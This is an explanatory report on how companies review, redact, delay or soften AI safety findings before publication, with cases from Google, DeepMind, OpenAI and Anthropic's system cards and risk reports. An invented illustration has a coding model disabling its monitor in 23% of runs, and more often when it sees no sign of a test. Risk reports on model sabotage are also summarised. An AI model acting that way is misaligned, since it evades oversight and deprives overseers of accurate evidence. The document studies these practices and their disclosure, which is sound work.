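# Pre-publication review and editorial control over AI safety findings

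## What happens to a safety finding before it is published

In publication review, someone other than the authors reads a draft and may comment on it, cut it, delay it or block it. Drug companies, universities and intelligence agencies practise forms of it. In AI safety, the drafts concern what an AI system can do, how it behaves without human direction, and whether its safeguards work. The companies that build the most capable systems also own much of the evidence about them, including unreleased models, training records and logs of how their own staff use the models. Many of the important findings therefore go through a company before they are published, either because its employees wrote them or because outsiders needed its permission to see the evidence.

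Some of this review improves findings, and some of it protects information that should stay secret. It also gives people who would prefer a mild result a chance to get one. Softening here means a change before publication that makes a finding look less worrying, less certain or less important than its authors' evidence supports. Correcting a mistake that a reviewer found is not softening, even if it weakens the finding.

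### Five kinds of document

Safety findings mostly reach the public in one of five forms. The most familiar is the research paper, in which a developer's staff, academics or both describe a method and a result.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's employees write it, although it may include outside testers' results. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide which findings to include.

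In a risk report, a developer publishes its argument and evidence about how much risk its models pose. In February 2026 Anthropic, Claude's developer, wrote one about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means actions the model might take on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic examined eight ways this could happen, gave four general reasons to think them unlikely, and judged the overall risk to be very low but not negligible.

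An outside evaluator is an organisation, not owned by the developer, that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, is one example. Outside evaluators write their own reports. An embedded evaluator is one whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, though people in the field use the label more loosely. The research nonprofit Transluce calls its six weeks at OpenAI an embedded assessment, but warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff's access will not be comparable to an employee's.

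The last kind of document is the expert report for governments, in which scientists summarise the state of knowledge for ministers and officials. The International AI Safety Report, whose writing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads, is the best known. These reports mostly contain no new tests and depend on the other four kinds of document, so if someone softened a finding in a system card, a government report may repeat the softened version.

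### One finding and the people who may touch it

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes software with little supervision. (The case is invented.) Two of its researchers give the model 200 programming tasks on a computer where a monitor records everything it does and slows it down a little. They write:

> The model switched off the monitor in 46 of 200 runs (23%), and its predecessor did so in 12 of 200 (6%). The model's rate was 35% in the 120 runs where its written reasoning contained no hint that the task might be a test.

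By the time a draft exists, the authors have already chosen which tasks to run and which results to mention. Their research manager reads the draft next, may ask for more runs, and often decides whether the result belongs in a paper, the system card or an internal memo. Lawyers look for trade secrets, breaches of contract and sentences that a plaintiff or regulator might quote. Communications staff consider the headline, the timing and whether a phrase such as "switched off the monitor" is necessary.

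Funders and governments are sometimes involved too. A funder may have a contractual right to see the draft of work it paid for. University researchers can protect themselves with an academic freedom agreement, which is a contract or university rule that guarantees their right to publish whatever they find. A government may have a say if its testers took part or if the text touches on national security. Government approval of a document before its release, on security or policy grounds, is called clearance. Government testers work with developers. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerns voluntary agreements with the American and British testing institutes.

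### Five powers

These people may hold different rights over the finding. From weakest to strongest, the rights are to comment, redact, delay, veto, and decide beforehand what anyone may study.

Someone with a right to comment can suggest changes, but the authors decide whether to make them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It sent the four companies a draft a week before publication, explicitly as notice and not for approval, and made minor edits in response. A manager with only this right could ask the researchers to reword the monitor finding to say "tool misuse", and they could refuse.

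They might not say no if the same manager decides their next promotion. Outside evaluators face similar pressure. METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, that it set a relatively high bar for objecting to cuts, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, so these omissions may not have softened the text. Still, a company's likely reaction can shape a text before the company sees it.

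Redaction means removing specific information from a document before publishing the rest. In the invented case, the developer could remove the 35% figure, arguing that it reveals how the company reads its models' reasoning, and keep the 23% figure. Removed information is material if it would change a reader's view of the conclusion. The 35% figure is clearly material because it suggests that the model behaves worse when it detects no sign of a test, which is mostly the situation in real use.

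A company can also leave a report's conclusions intact but remove the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know this because METR had the right to publish a redaction statement, a note on whether anything was removed, why, and whether the conclusions depend on it.

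A right to delay publication does not change the wording of a finding. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. If the developer holds the monitor finding for 90 days, it can use that time to repair the weakness. But if it also releases the model in the second week, customers go most of the 90 days without being told about a weakness they might have wanted to know about.

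A veto is a right to block publication of a document or a conclusion in it. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside testers to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before they publish. A right of approval is a veto even if its holder never refuses anyone, since authors who know that one sentence could block a report have a reason to soften it. Some vetoes cover only a class of results. Transluce will have editorial control over its report on OpenAI but may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version. If the model in the invented case were internal-only, that committee would get the whole finding, but it would not be published.

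Silent exit is a participant's right to leave an assessment before publication without the public learning of it, and it comes close to a veto. METR offered it to the companies in its pilot. If another company had joined and then left, readers of the final report could not tell.

A developer has the most control over a finding before anyone drafts it. If the developer never lets the testers read the model's reasoning, they cannot produce the 35% figure, so there is nothing to cut. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for checking whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, into something dangerous. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation was in scope only if, among other things, OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. A narrow brief like this can be sensible when time is short,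 but it determines in advance which criticisms can appear. A developer can also narrow the brief during the review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment at Anthropic, notes that the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on that check.

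This ranking is rough. A right to redact any non-public information can do far more to a report than a two-week delay.

### The forms softening takes

Six kinds of change account for most of what a reviewer could do to the invented finding:

| Form | What the public gets |
|---|---|
| Milder words | "The model occasionally interacted with monitoring tools in unexpected ways." |
| Missing denominator | "Across our testing we saw 46 such cases." |
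| Dropped result | The 23% stays and the 35% goes. |
| Changed comparison | "The rate was below the 31% we measured for a competitor's older model", with no mention of the predecessor's 6%. |
| Late release | The original passage, word for word, five months after the model went on sale. |
| No release | A system card with no trace of the test. |

Everything in the table can be done without writing a false sentence, so checking a published text for errors will not catch much of it. A missing denominator is probably the easiest to notice. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state precisely what they measured and how they calculated it, and a bare "46 cases" plainly does not do that. A dropped result is much harder to spot, because a reader would need a list of everything the authors ran.

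Real cases are less clear than the table. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but also said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matches Anthropic's central estimate, which the company had reason to think was high, but it gives a reassuring answer to a question that was still open. That looks like mild softening, though a reasonable person could call it a fair summary.

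### Good reasons to cut

Protecting trade secrets is the most common reason for withholding information in the cases above. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training methods as examples of what the company cannot share, and few people would expect a firm to give these to its rivals. METR reviewed all five cuts in the Opus 4.6 risk report and judged that disclosure would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought part of one passage could have been published with little harm to the company.

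Some information helps attackers. If the published monitor finding included the exact commands that the model used, other people could use them too. The same reasoning supports some delays. For example, OpenAI asks anyone who reports a security hole in its systems to keep the details private while it works on a fix.

Privacy is a less common but real concern. Publishing transcripts from everyday use can expose what customers wrote. Anthropic relied on a small survey of its own employees to argue that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities, and publishing all their answers could reveal who said what.

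Accuracy is another reason for review, and OpenAI cites it alongside confidentiality as its reason for approving outsiders' publications. Suppose an engineer reads the draft about the monitor and points out that in six of the 46 runs the monitor had crashed by itself. The correct figure is then 40 of 200, or 20%. The finding is less worrying, and the public is better informed because of the review. Similarly, during the Opus 4.6 review, METR had marked as significant its complaint that Anthropic gave too little information on whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking. METR downgraded the complaint to minor after Anthropic privately supplied more detail, including the fact that its automated scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had checked those by hand.

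### Telling a legitimate cut from a softened finding

A reader who sees only the final text can't tell a legitimate cut from a softened finding. A lawyer might strike the 35% figure in good faith to protect a monitoring method, or a communications officer might strike it because it looks terrible, and the published page would be the same. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, has terms with OpenAI that try to separate the two motives. As quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The motives are still hard to separate because a finding can easily be both confidential and unfavorable.

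Earlier drafts would be the most direct evidence, but companies treat them as confidential. In its gpt-oss review, METR originally mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. METR removed the reference at OpenAI's request and added a footnote saying that its conclusions had not changed.

Even a parliamentary committee may not get to see evidence that a company has cut from a safety assessment. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic on what basis it had cut material from METR's assessment of the company's research. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including the estimate that its models were improving at around twice the earlier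 rate, so the cuts do not seem to have hidden a verdict that the company disputed. But the missing evidence was too commercially sensitive to give to the committee, and White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". For now, readers have to rely on METR's word that the missing evidence supports its published conclusions.

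## Company review of staff research papers

A researcher at an AI company usually needs the company's permission before submitting a paper to a conference or journal. Outsiders know most about Google's review process in 2020, because reporters obtained internal web pages, emails and drafts. Information about other companies, and about Google since then, comes mainly from former researchers and anonymous sources.

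### From draft to approval

If the two researchers in the invented monitor case had wanted to turn their finding into a conference paper at Google in 2020, they would have had to submit the draft for internal review at least two weeks before the conference's deadline. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research at the time, mentioned the rule in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces in full.

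Reviewers check whether a paper reveals intellectual property, such as trade secrets. For an ordinary paper, that may be the only check. If the subject is sensitive, lawyers, policy staff and public relations staff may also read it. The reviewers can approve the paper, ask for changes or decide it is unsuitable for submission.

Staff often missed the two-week requirement. Vice describes a letter in which Google Walkout for Real Change, a staff protest group, reported that most past approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. The group was not neutral, but if its figures are right, managers usually did not enforce the rule and could still use it against a paper they disliked.

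Neither Dean's email nor the press accounts of Google's internal guidance mention a formal appeal for researchers who disagreed with the reviewers. They could argue with the reviewers, complain to a more senior manager, publish without Google's name on the paper, or resign. The cases below include examples of all four.

Companies can review papers much more narrowly than this. For *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a company's AI governance officer studied the company's own governance work, using a workshop with eight participants. According to the paper's ethics statement, the company read the manuscript only to check for proprietary or commercially sensitive information, and did not edit or block any findings, including those about problems and limitations. An employee wrote that statement, so it isn't independent proof, but it commits the company to a specific claim that colleagues could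 contradict.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google added another step to its review of research papers. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that Google told researchers on internal web pages to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. These included face analysis, sentiment analysis (inferring people's feelings or opinions) and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation.

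Under its review policy, Google treated dozens of topics as sensitive, including recommendation systems, location data, home security, self-driving vehicles, telecoms, insurance, the oil industry, religion, COVID-19, China, Iran, Israel and bias in its own services. Google or its sister companies did business in several of these areas. Three employees said the policy began in June 2020.

Reuters found three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light:

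| Subject of the paper | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | "Concerns" that the technology can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" | The systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content" |
| Understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes by Google Translate | A softer reference: the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, had to "review and fix inaccurate translations" |
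| Leaks of training data | A description of how leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | No mention of these legal risks |

The evidence is strongest for the paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks what a person sees next on a site such as YouTube. Reuters saw a draft, and someone read its reporters the internal correspondence. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. A researcher later told the reviewers that the authors had removed every reference to Google products. The draft had named YouTube and warned of political polarisation.

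Both versions of the sentence in the table could be true, because a recommendation system can spread false or accurate information depending on how engineers build it. In the manager's defense, *What are you optimizing for?*, the version of the paper posted in July 2021, describes how companies changed real recommendation systems to serve values such as fairness, well-being and factual accuracy, so an optimistic sentence suits its subject. But readers of a paper about fixing these systems presumably want to know what was wrong with them. Replacing the harms with the corresponding benefits is softening, unless the authors had come to doubt their warning, and nothing in the correspondence that Reuters described suggests they had.

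The published paper gave no credit to Google's researchers, and Reuters could not find out why. The account of the translation paper is weaker, because it rests on one anonymous source. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, said publicly that if Google blocked appropriate research on grounds that good peer review would not support, it had "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the Reuters story.

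### Lawyers' edits to a privacy paper

More detail came out later about the third paper in the table, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020). Four of its twelve authors worked at Google. The researchers showed that a language model can sometimes repeat pieces of the text it was trained on word for word. If that text contains private information, anyone who can query the model may be able to extract it.

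The team generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an OpenAI model. They picked out 1,800 to which GPT-2 assigned a suspiciously high probability, for instance one much higher than a smaller model assigned to the same words. They searched for these on the web by hand and found that 604 contained text copied exactly from the training data. About 13% of those 604 included names or contact details.

Reviewing this paper for publication took more than 100 emails. In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, the lead author and a Google researcher, wrote to hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. Reuters saw the email, and BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports its contents. According to Carlini, the lawyers required changing "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". He said they also required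 deleting the words "breach" and "sensitive", the finding that the model leaked copyrighted content, and references to Google technology.

Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said that it had no problem with the topic, but that the lawyers had edited the paper thoroughly because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

That defence works for part of the list. "Breach" and "sensitive" have particular meanings in data protection law, and a computer scientist could easily misuse them. A lawyer could also reasonably have warned in 2020 against drawing legal conclusions from this research, as Carlini himself later did. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025), he explained that he looks for leaks of personal data, not copied books or art, and that his evidence probably doesn't apply directly to copyright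 cases.

"Concerns" and "dangers" are not legal terms. The finding that the model reproduced copyrighted text isn't a legal opinion either, because whether the model copied copyrighted text is a separate question from whether the copying was lawful. The lawyers could have asked the authors to state that they took no position on the law.

The version of the abstract that circulated in December 2020 used "For example" to introduce the finding that larger models leak more. In the version now online, Carlini and colleagues use "Worryingly" instead. Carlini had complained in his email that lawyers made authors replace words such as "worrying". He and his co-authors may have restored a word that the lawyers removed, or they may simply have revised the sentence.

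The legal argument still reached the public, because eight of the twelve authors did not work for Google and four of those eight published it themselves. In *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) wrote that memorising personal data probably fails the European requirement of "appropriate security". They showed GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model, reproducing about a page of a Harry Potter novel, and argued that such copying weakens one of the AI industry's defences in copyright disputes. Google's review determined only what its own staff could put their names to, but it might well have kept the argument from the public if all twelve authors had worked at Google.

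### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru co-led the ethical AI team with Mitchell. In 2020 she, four Google colleagues and some outside researchers wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and biases. Google ordered her to retract it, and she left the company within weeks. Platformer published two emails, one with her account and one with Dean's.

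Gebru and Google agree on much of what happened. The authors submitted the draft for internal review one day before they needed an answer. Someone at Google approved it, and the authors sent it to a conference. A group from several departments later concluded that it fell below Google's standard for publication. Dean and another executive made the final decision. Gebru demanded to know whom they had consulted and exactly what each person had said, and Google would not tell her.

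Dean said the authors had broken the two-week rule and left out relevant work. According to him, they described the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research on efficiency, and raised concerns about bias but ignored recent work on reducing it. In February 2021, he added that citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" was a problem. Gebru defended the citation and told Reuters that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the paper.

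Gebru described the process very differently. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the project before she began writing, sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, and waited two months without getting comments from those teams. Then, at a meeting called at a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her she had to retract the paper by 27 November. She could not have the criticisms in writing, but her own manager could read them to her from a document marked privileged and confidential. She wrote a detailed reply, which she said management ignored.

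Dean and Gebru also gave conflicting accounts of her departure. Dean said she had threatened to resign unless Google met her conditions, and that Google accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google fired her. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she tweeted that she had asked to negotiate.

If the environmental figure was wrong by a factor of a hundred, a reviewer was right to object, and missing citations are also a fair complaint. The remedy is harder to justify, because authors can add citations and correct a figure in an afternoon, and conferences expect revisions. Dean's email does not mention offering the authors a chance to revise, and Gebru wrote that she had asked what they could change. Whatever the merits of the criticisms, this looks more like a veto than peer review. The two-week rule is also a weak reason, given how often Google's staff seem to have missed it.

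Despite the veto, a version of the paper appeared online in January 2021, without Google's name and with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among the authors. Mitchell said through a lawyer that Google had ordered her name removed. Google fired her the next month, saying she had moved electronic files outside the company. She said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Reuters could not establish whether the paper went through the sensitive topics review.

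### What Google promised to change

In February 2021 Google's research executives told staff at a meeting that they would revise the process before July. Reuters heard an hour-long recording of the meeting, and two people confirmed its contents. Dean conceded that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules, and Ghahramani told staff that the company had to get comfortable with research that criticised it. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said that teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and help its authors through review, and that most papers would not need extra vetting.

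These changes affected how papers entered the process. A questionnaire can spare harmless papers a long review, and clearer rules help authors plan, but neither limits what a lawyer may change during review. In BusinessLIVE's account of the meeting, nobody promised authors the right to see reviewers' names or to appeal to someone independent, both of which Gebru had lacked.

### DeepMind's tighter rules

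Carlini stayed at Google for another four years. In 2023 the company merged his group, Google Brain, into DeepMind, its London-based AI lab. He left in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder since he joined. He said he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientists should write papers without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He wrote that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs. He praised his colleagues and direct managers, and chose not to publish his specific complaints.

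Weeks later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting, more bureaucracy, and an embargo of up to six months on some generative AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive.

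The scientists also described restrictions on unflattering results. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind refused to publish some papers that revealed sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main AI model, or compared it unfavourably with competitors. DeepMind also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* likewise reports that DeepMind held back work exposing flaws in OpenAI's models.

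In its reply, DeepMind did not dispute that its rules had changed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the company said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. The more serious allegation, about unflattering results, therefore rests on anonymous testimony. Seven people is a fair number for a story like this, and Carlini's signed statement fits with what they said about approval getting harder, though he did not say that anyone had blocked a paper for making Gemini look bad.

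Tighter rules may also have changed who works at DeepMind. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks where AI researchers work, estimates that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the new publication rules. It also coincided with rivals' huge pay offers, low morale and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would be a mistake to attribute much of it to publication review. Still, if the researchers who care most about publishing are the most likely to leave, a company's reviewers will over time see fewer papers they want to stop.

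In August 2026, Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics feared that the team would lose independence and access. It is unclear whether the move changes who approves the team's papers.

Carlini joined Anthropic expecting to be able to publish safety research, because the people he met there did not want safety to be a competitive advantage. He wrote this before he started work and admitted that he had received assurances other researchers might not get, so it is weak evidence about how Anthropic treats its staff's papers in general.

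### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported a similar conflict on OpenAI's economic research team. The team studied AI's economic effects rather than how models behave, but a finding that AI will put people out of work is awkward for an AI company in much the same way.

Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, had left that September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* says that in an internal farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED got his words from other people. At least one other team member had also left. *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*, a Particle.news summary, says four people familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release studies that emphasised AI's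 economic downsides.

OpenAI answered that its economists still publish rigorous, policy-relevant analysis. Cunningham, who now works on AI capabilities and evaluation methods at the evaluator METR, co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, according to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*. This gives OpenAI's answer some support, but a company can publish rigorous studies of one subject while holding back studies of another.

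After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems with AI. Dean had made a related complaint about Gebru's paper, which he thought described harms without discussing the work under way to reduce them. It is often good advice to discuss solutions, because readers need to know whether a problem has a fix. But requiring this for publication would be a bad rule, because some problems have no fix yet and the public may need to hear about those first.

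There is less evidence about OpenAI than about Google in 2020. Reporters could compare Google's drafts with the published papers, but no such pair of texts has emerged from OpenAI's economics team. A reader can reasonably believe that the team faced pressure, but can't tell which finding, if any, the company softened.

### Whether secrecy explains the edits

Commercial secrecy is one reason companies delay publishing staff research. A paper describing a better way to train a model could help a competitor copy the method, and a six-month embargo gives the company a head start. Google had more reason to worry about this in 2025 than in 2020, because by then it was competing directly with OpenAI.

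Secrecy explains much less of what happened in 2020. Google's standard review already looked for trade secrets, so the company didn't need a new layer for that. On an internal page, Google gave other reasons: projects that seemed inoffensive could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Changing "concerns" to "considerations" doesn't hide any technique. The main experiment in Carlini's paper used a competitor's model, and Gebru's paper discussed problems that OpenAI had already acknowledged about its own product. Fortune (2020) noted that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had a substantial section on some of the same bias and environmental issues and won a best paper award at a leading AI conference.

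Legal risk is a better explanation for the edits to Carlini's paper. If Google's own employees write that language models infringe copyright, someone suing Google will quote them, and a company would ordinarily want to avoid that. Carlini wrote in 2025 that lawyers in copyright cases often cite his papers, sometimes on opposite sides, and he quoted court filings and decisions that discuss them.

The reports about DeepMind suggest mixed motives. An unflattering comparison between Gemini and another public model contains little that a competitor couldn't discover by running both. Papers on flaws in other companies' systems don't contain Google's secrets. Giving the other company time to fix a flaw can justify delaying a paper for weeks or months, but not blocking it.

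Secrecy probably explains many of the delays at DeepMind, while concerns about reputation and legal exposure explain most of the documented wording changes. The dispute over Gebru's paper was at least partly about accuracy.

### Papers that nobody wrote

All of these cases involve people who pushed back. Researchers who expect a refusal can instead choose another subject, leaving no draft for a reviewer to change.

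Google's 2020 rules encouraged this fairly directly by telling researchers to consult lawyers and public relations staff before pursuing a sensitive topic. Career incentives have the same effect. One former DeepMind scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", so a researcher choosing between two equally interesting projects has good reason to pick the one that will pass review. Carlini could force his papers through and was free to resign. He called that freedom a huge privilege, and a junior researcher whose visa or next job depends on a manager's goodwill is unlikely to have it.

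Contracts can add to the pressure. Many DeepMind employees signed agreements not to disparage the company, and *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* report on their objections. Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause. One employee, speaking anonymously, thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" even if no court would enforce it. Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new hires' contracts, according to *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026), but staff want it to change the old contracts too. Such an agreement may make employees less inclined to propose a critical paper, even one the company would approve.

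Nobody knows how many papers have gone unpublished because of company review. Dean said in 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, which counts against the idea that Google suppressed the whole subject. But a count of published papers leaves out those that failed review and those that nobody started. Approval rates can also mislead, because if researchers learn to submit only what will pass, a strict company could truthfully report that it approves nearly everything.

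Shelving completed studies is a related problem. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that a company can mislead people without fabricating results, by choosing which real results to publish, including those that show no harm purely by chance. Suppose a product is harmful and a company runs ten independent studies, each with a 30% chance of missing the harm. The chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The company could publish that study with an accurate account of its methods and still leave readers with a false belief. The paper gives the example of a platform that announces a successful attempt to reduce hate speech. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was its first attempt or the first that worked.

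Access to internal records would help identify shelved studies, since someone ran them and probably kept the data. It would help much less with papers that were never written, because a researcher who drops an idea when she expects a refusal has no reason to record it.

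## How system cards and risk reports are drafted and worded

Researchers put their names on the papers they publish, so a reviewer who wants milder wording has to persuade them. A system card or risk report states the company's position, so there may be no author to object. Its wording can also end up differing from what the evidence supports, because several people may handle a result between the test and the published sentence. The examples below come from Anthropic, largely because METR has published comparisons of parts of Anthropic's risk reports with the evidence behind them.

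### Who writes them

In February 2026 Anthropic began a series of risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, and said it expected to publish one every three to six months. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and discusses safeguards as well as abilities. Much of its discussion of abilities comes from the system cards.

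A risk report is partly a summary of summaries. Staff run a test and describe it in a system card, someone condenses that description for the body of the risk report, and the executive summary condenses it again.

Anthropic named the people involved when it published a pilot report in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the main report. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the internal review for the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. METR, which reviewed the pilot report from outside, received the team's draft review and the main report without redactions. Anthropic published both reviews with the report.

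For its later report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the redacted passages available to the same team and to its technical employees more broadly. Many employees could therefore notice if the public version misrepresented the full one, but they would still have to be willing to complain.

Outsiders supply some of the results. For its sections on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and Deloitte graded the plans that people wrote in one of the trials. Individual judgement also affects the results well before drafting begins. In one set of tests of research ability, the designer personally judged how low a model's score had to be to rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher.

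The pilot's list of contributors separates authors from reviewers but does not identify who approved the final text. For later reports, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an external review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the 186-page report of August 2026, which did include a review by Claude.

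### What launch dates do to the text

A system card has to be ready when the model is, so anything unfinished is published later or left out. Anthropic promised its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 for "shortly after the launch" and published it on 10 February, several days after the system card. Customers could use the model before they could read the full argument that it was unlikely to sabotage anything. The delay was short, but people outside the company could no longer use that argument to influence the decision to launch.

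Time also limits which tests staff can repeat. In one trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude's help scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8 times. The February risk report lists this result in the Opus 4.6 column, but the participants had used Opus 4, an older model. Anthropic added a note that it had not run the trial on Opus 4.6. The note makes the table accurate, and Opus 4.6 already had the stronger safeguards. But the newer model could have scored higher, and anyone who copies the number without the note will attribute Opus 4's result to Opus 4.6.

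Companies sometimes edit system cards after launch. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows readers what changed and when, with entries for 6, 10 and 17 February. Most of the listed edits are trivial, such as changing a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. One changed the scope of a commitment from "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" to "all future frontier models" that do so. Anthropic said the new wording matched its original promise in the previous model's card. Adding "frontier" could narrow the commitment, because a company could decide that a capable but cheaper model is not a frontier model.

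A model that never launches would not normally get a system card, but risk reports cover internal models too. Outsiders therefore learned from Anthropic's August risk report about an unreleased model that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic planned to use only internally. They learned late, because the report covers events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz remarks that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier and "now it seems like quite a while".

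### What sixteen employees said about Opus 4.6

In its February risk report, Anthropic had to assess whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, particularly AI research. The company's usual tests no longer provided reassurance. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set. In another set it scored 0.613, but a score below 0.6 was needed to rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's argument therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 technical staff.

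The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). The result became more reassuring on its way to the executive summary:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers | Eleven people chose "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" and five chose something else |
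| After follow-up | Fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one never directly answered |
| System card | Anthropic disclosed the five original answers and the follow-up |
| Body of the risk report | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" |
| Executive summary | The model is "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields |

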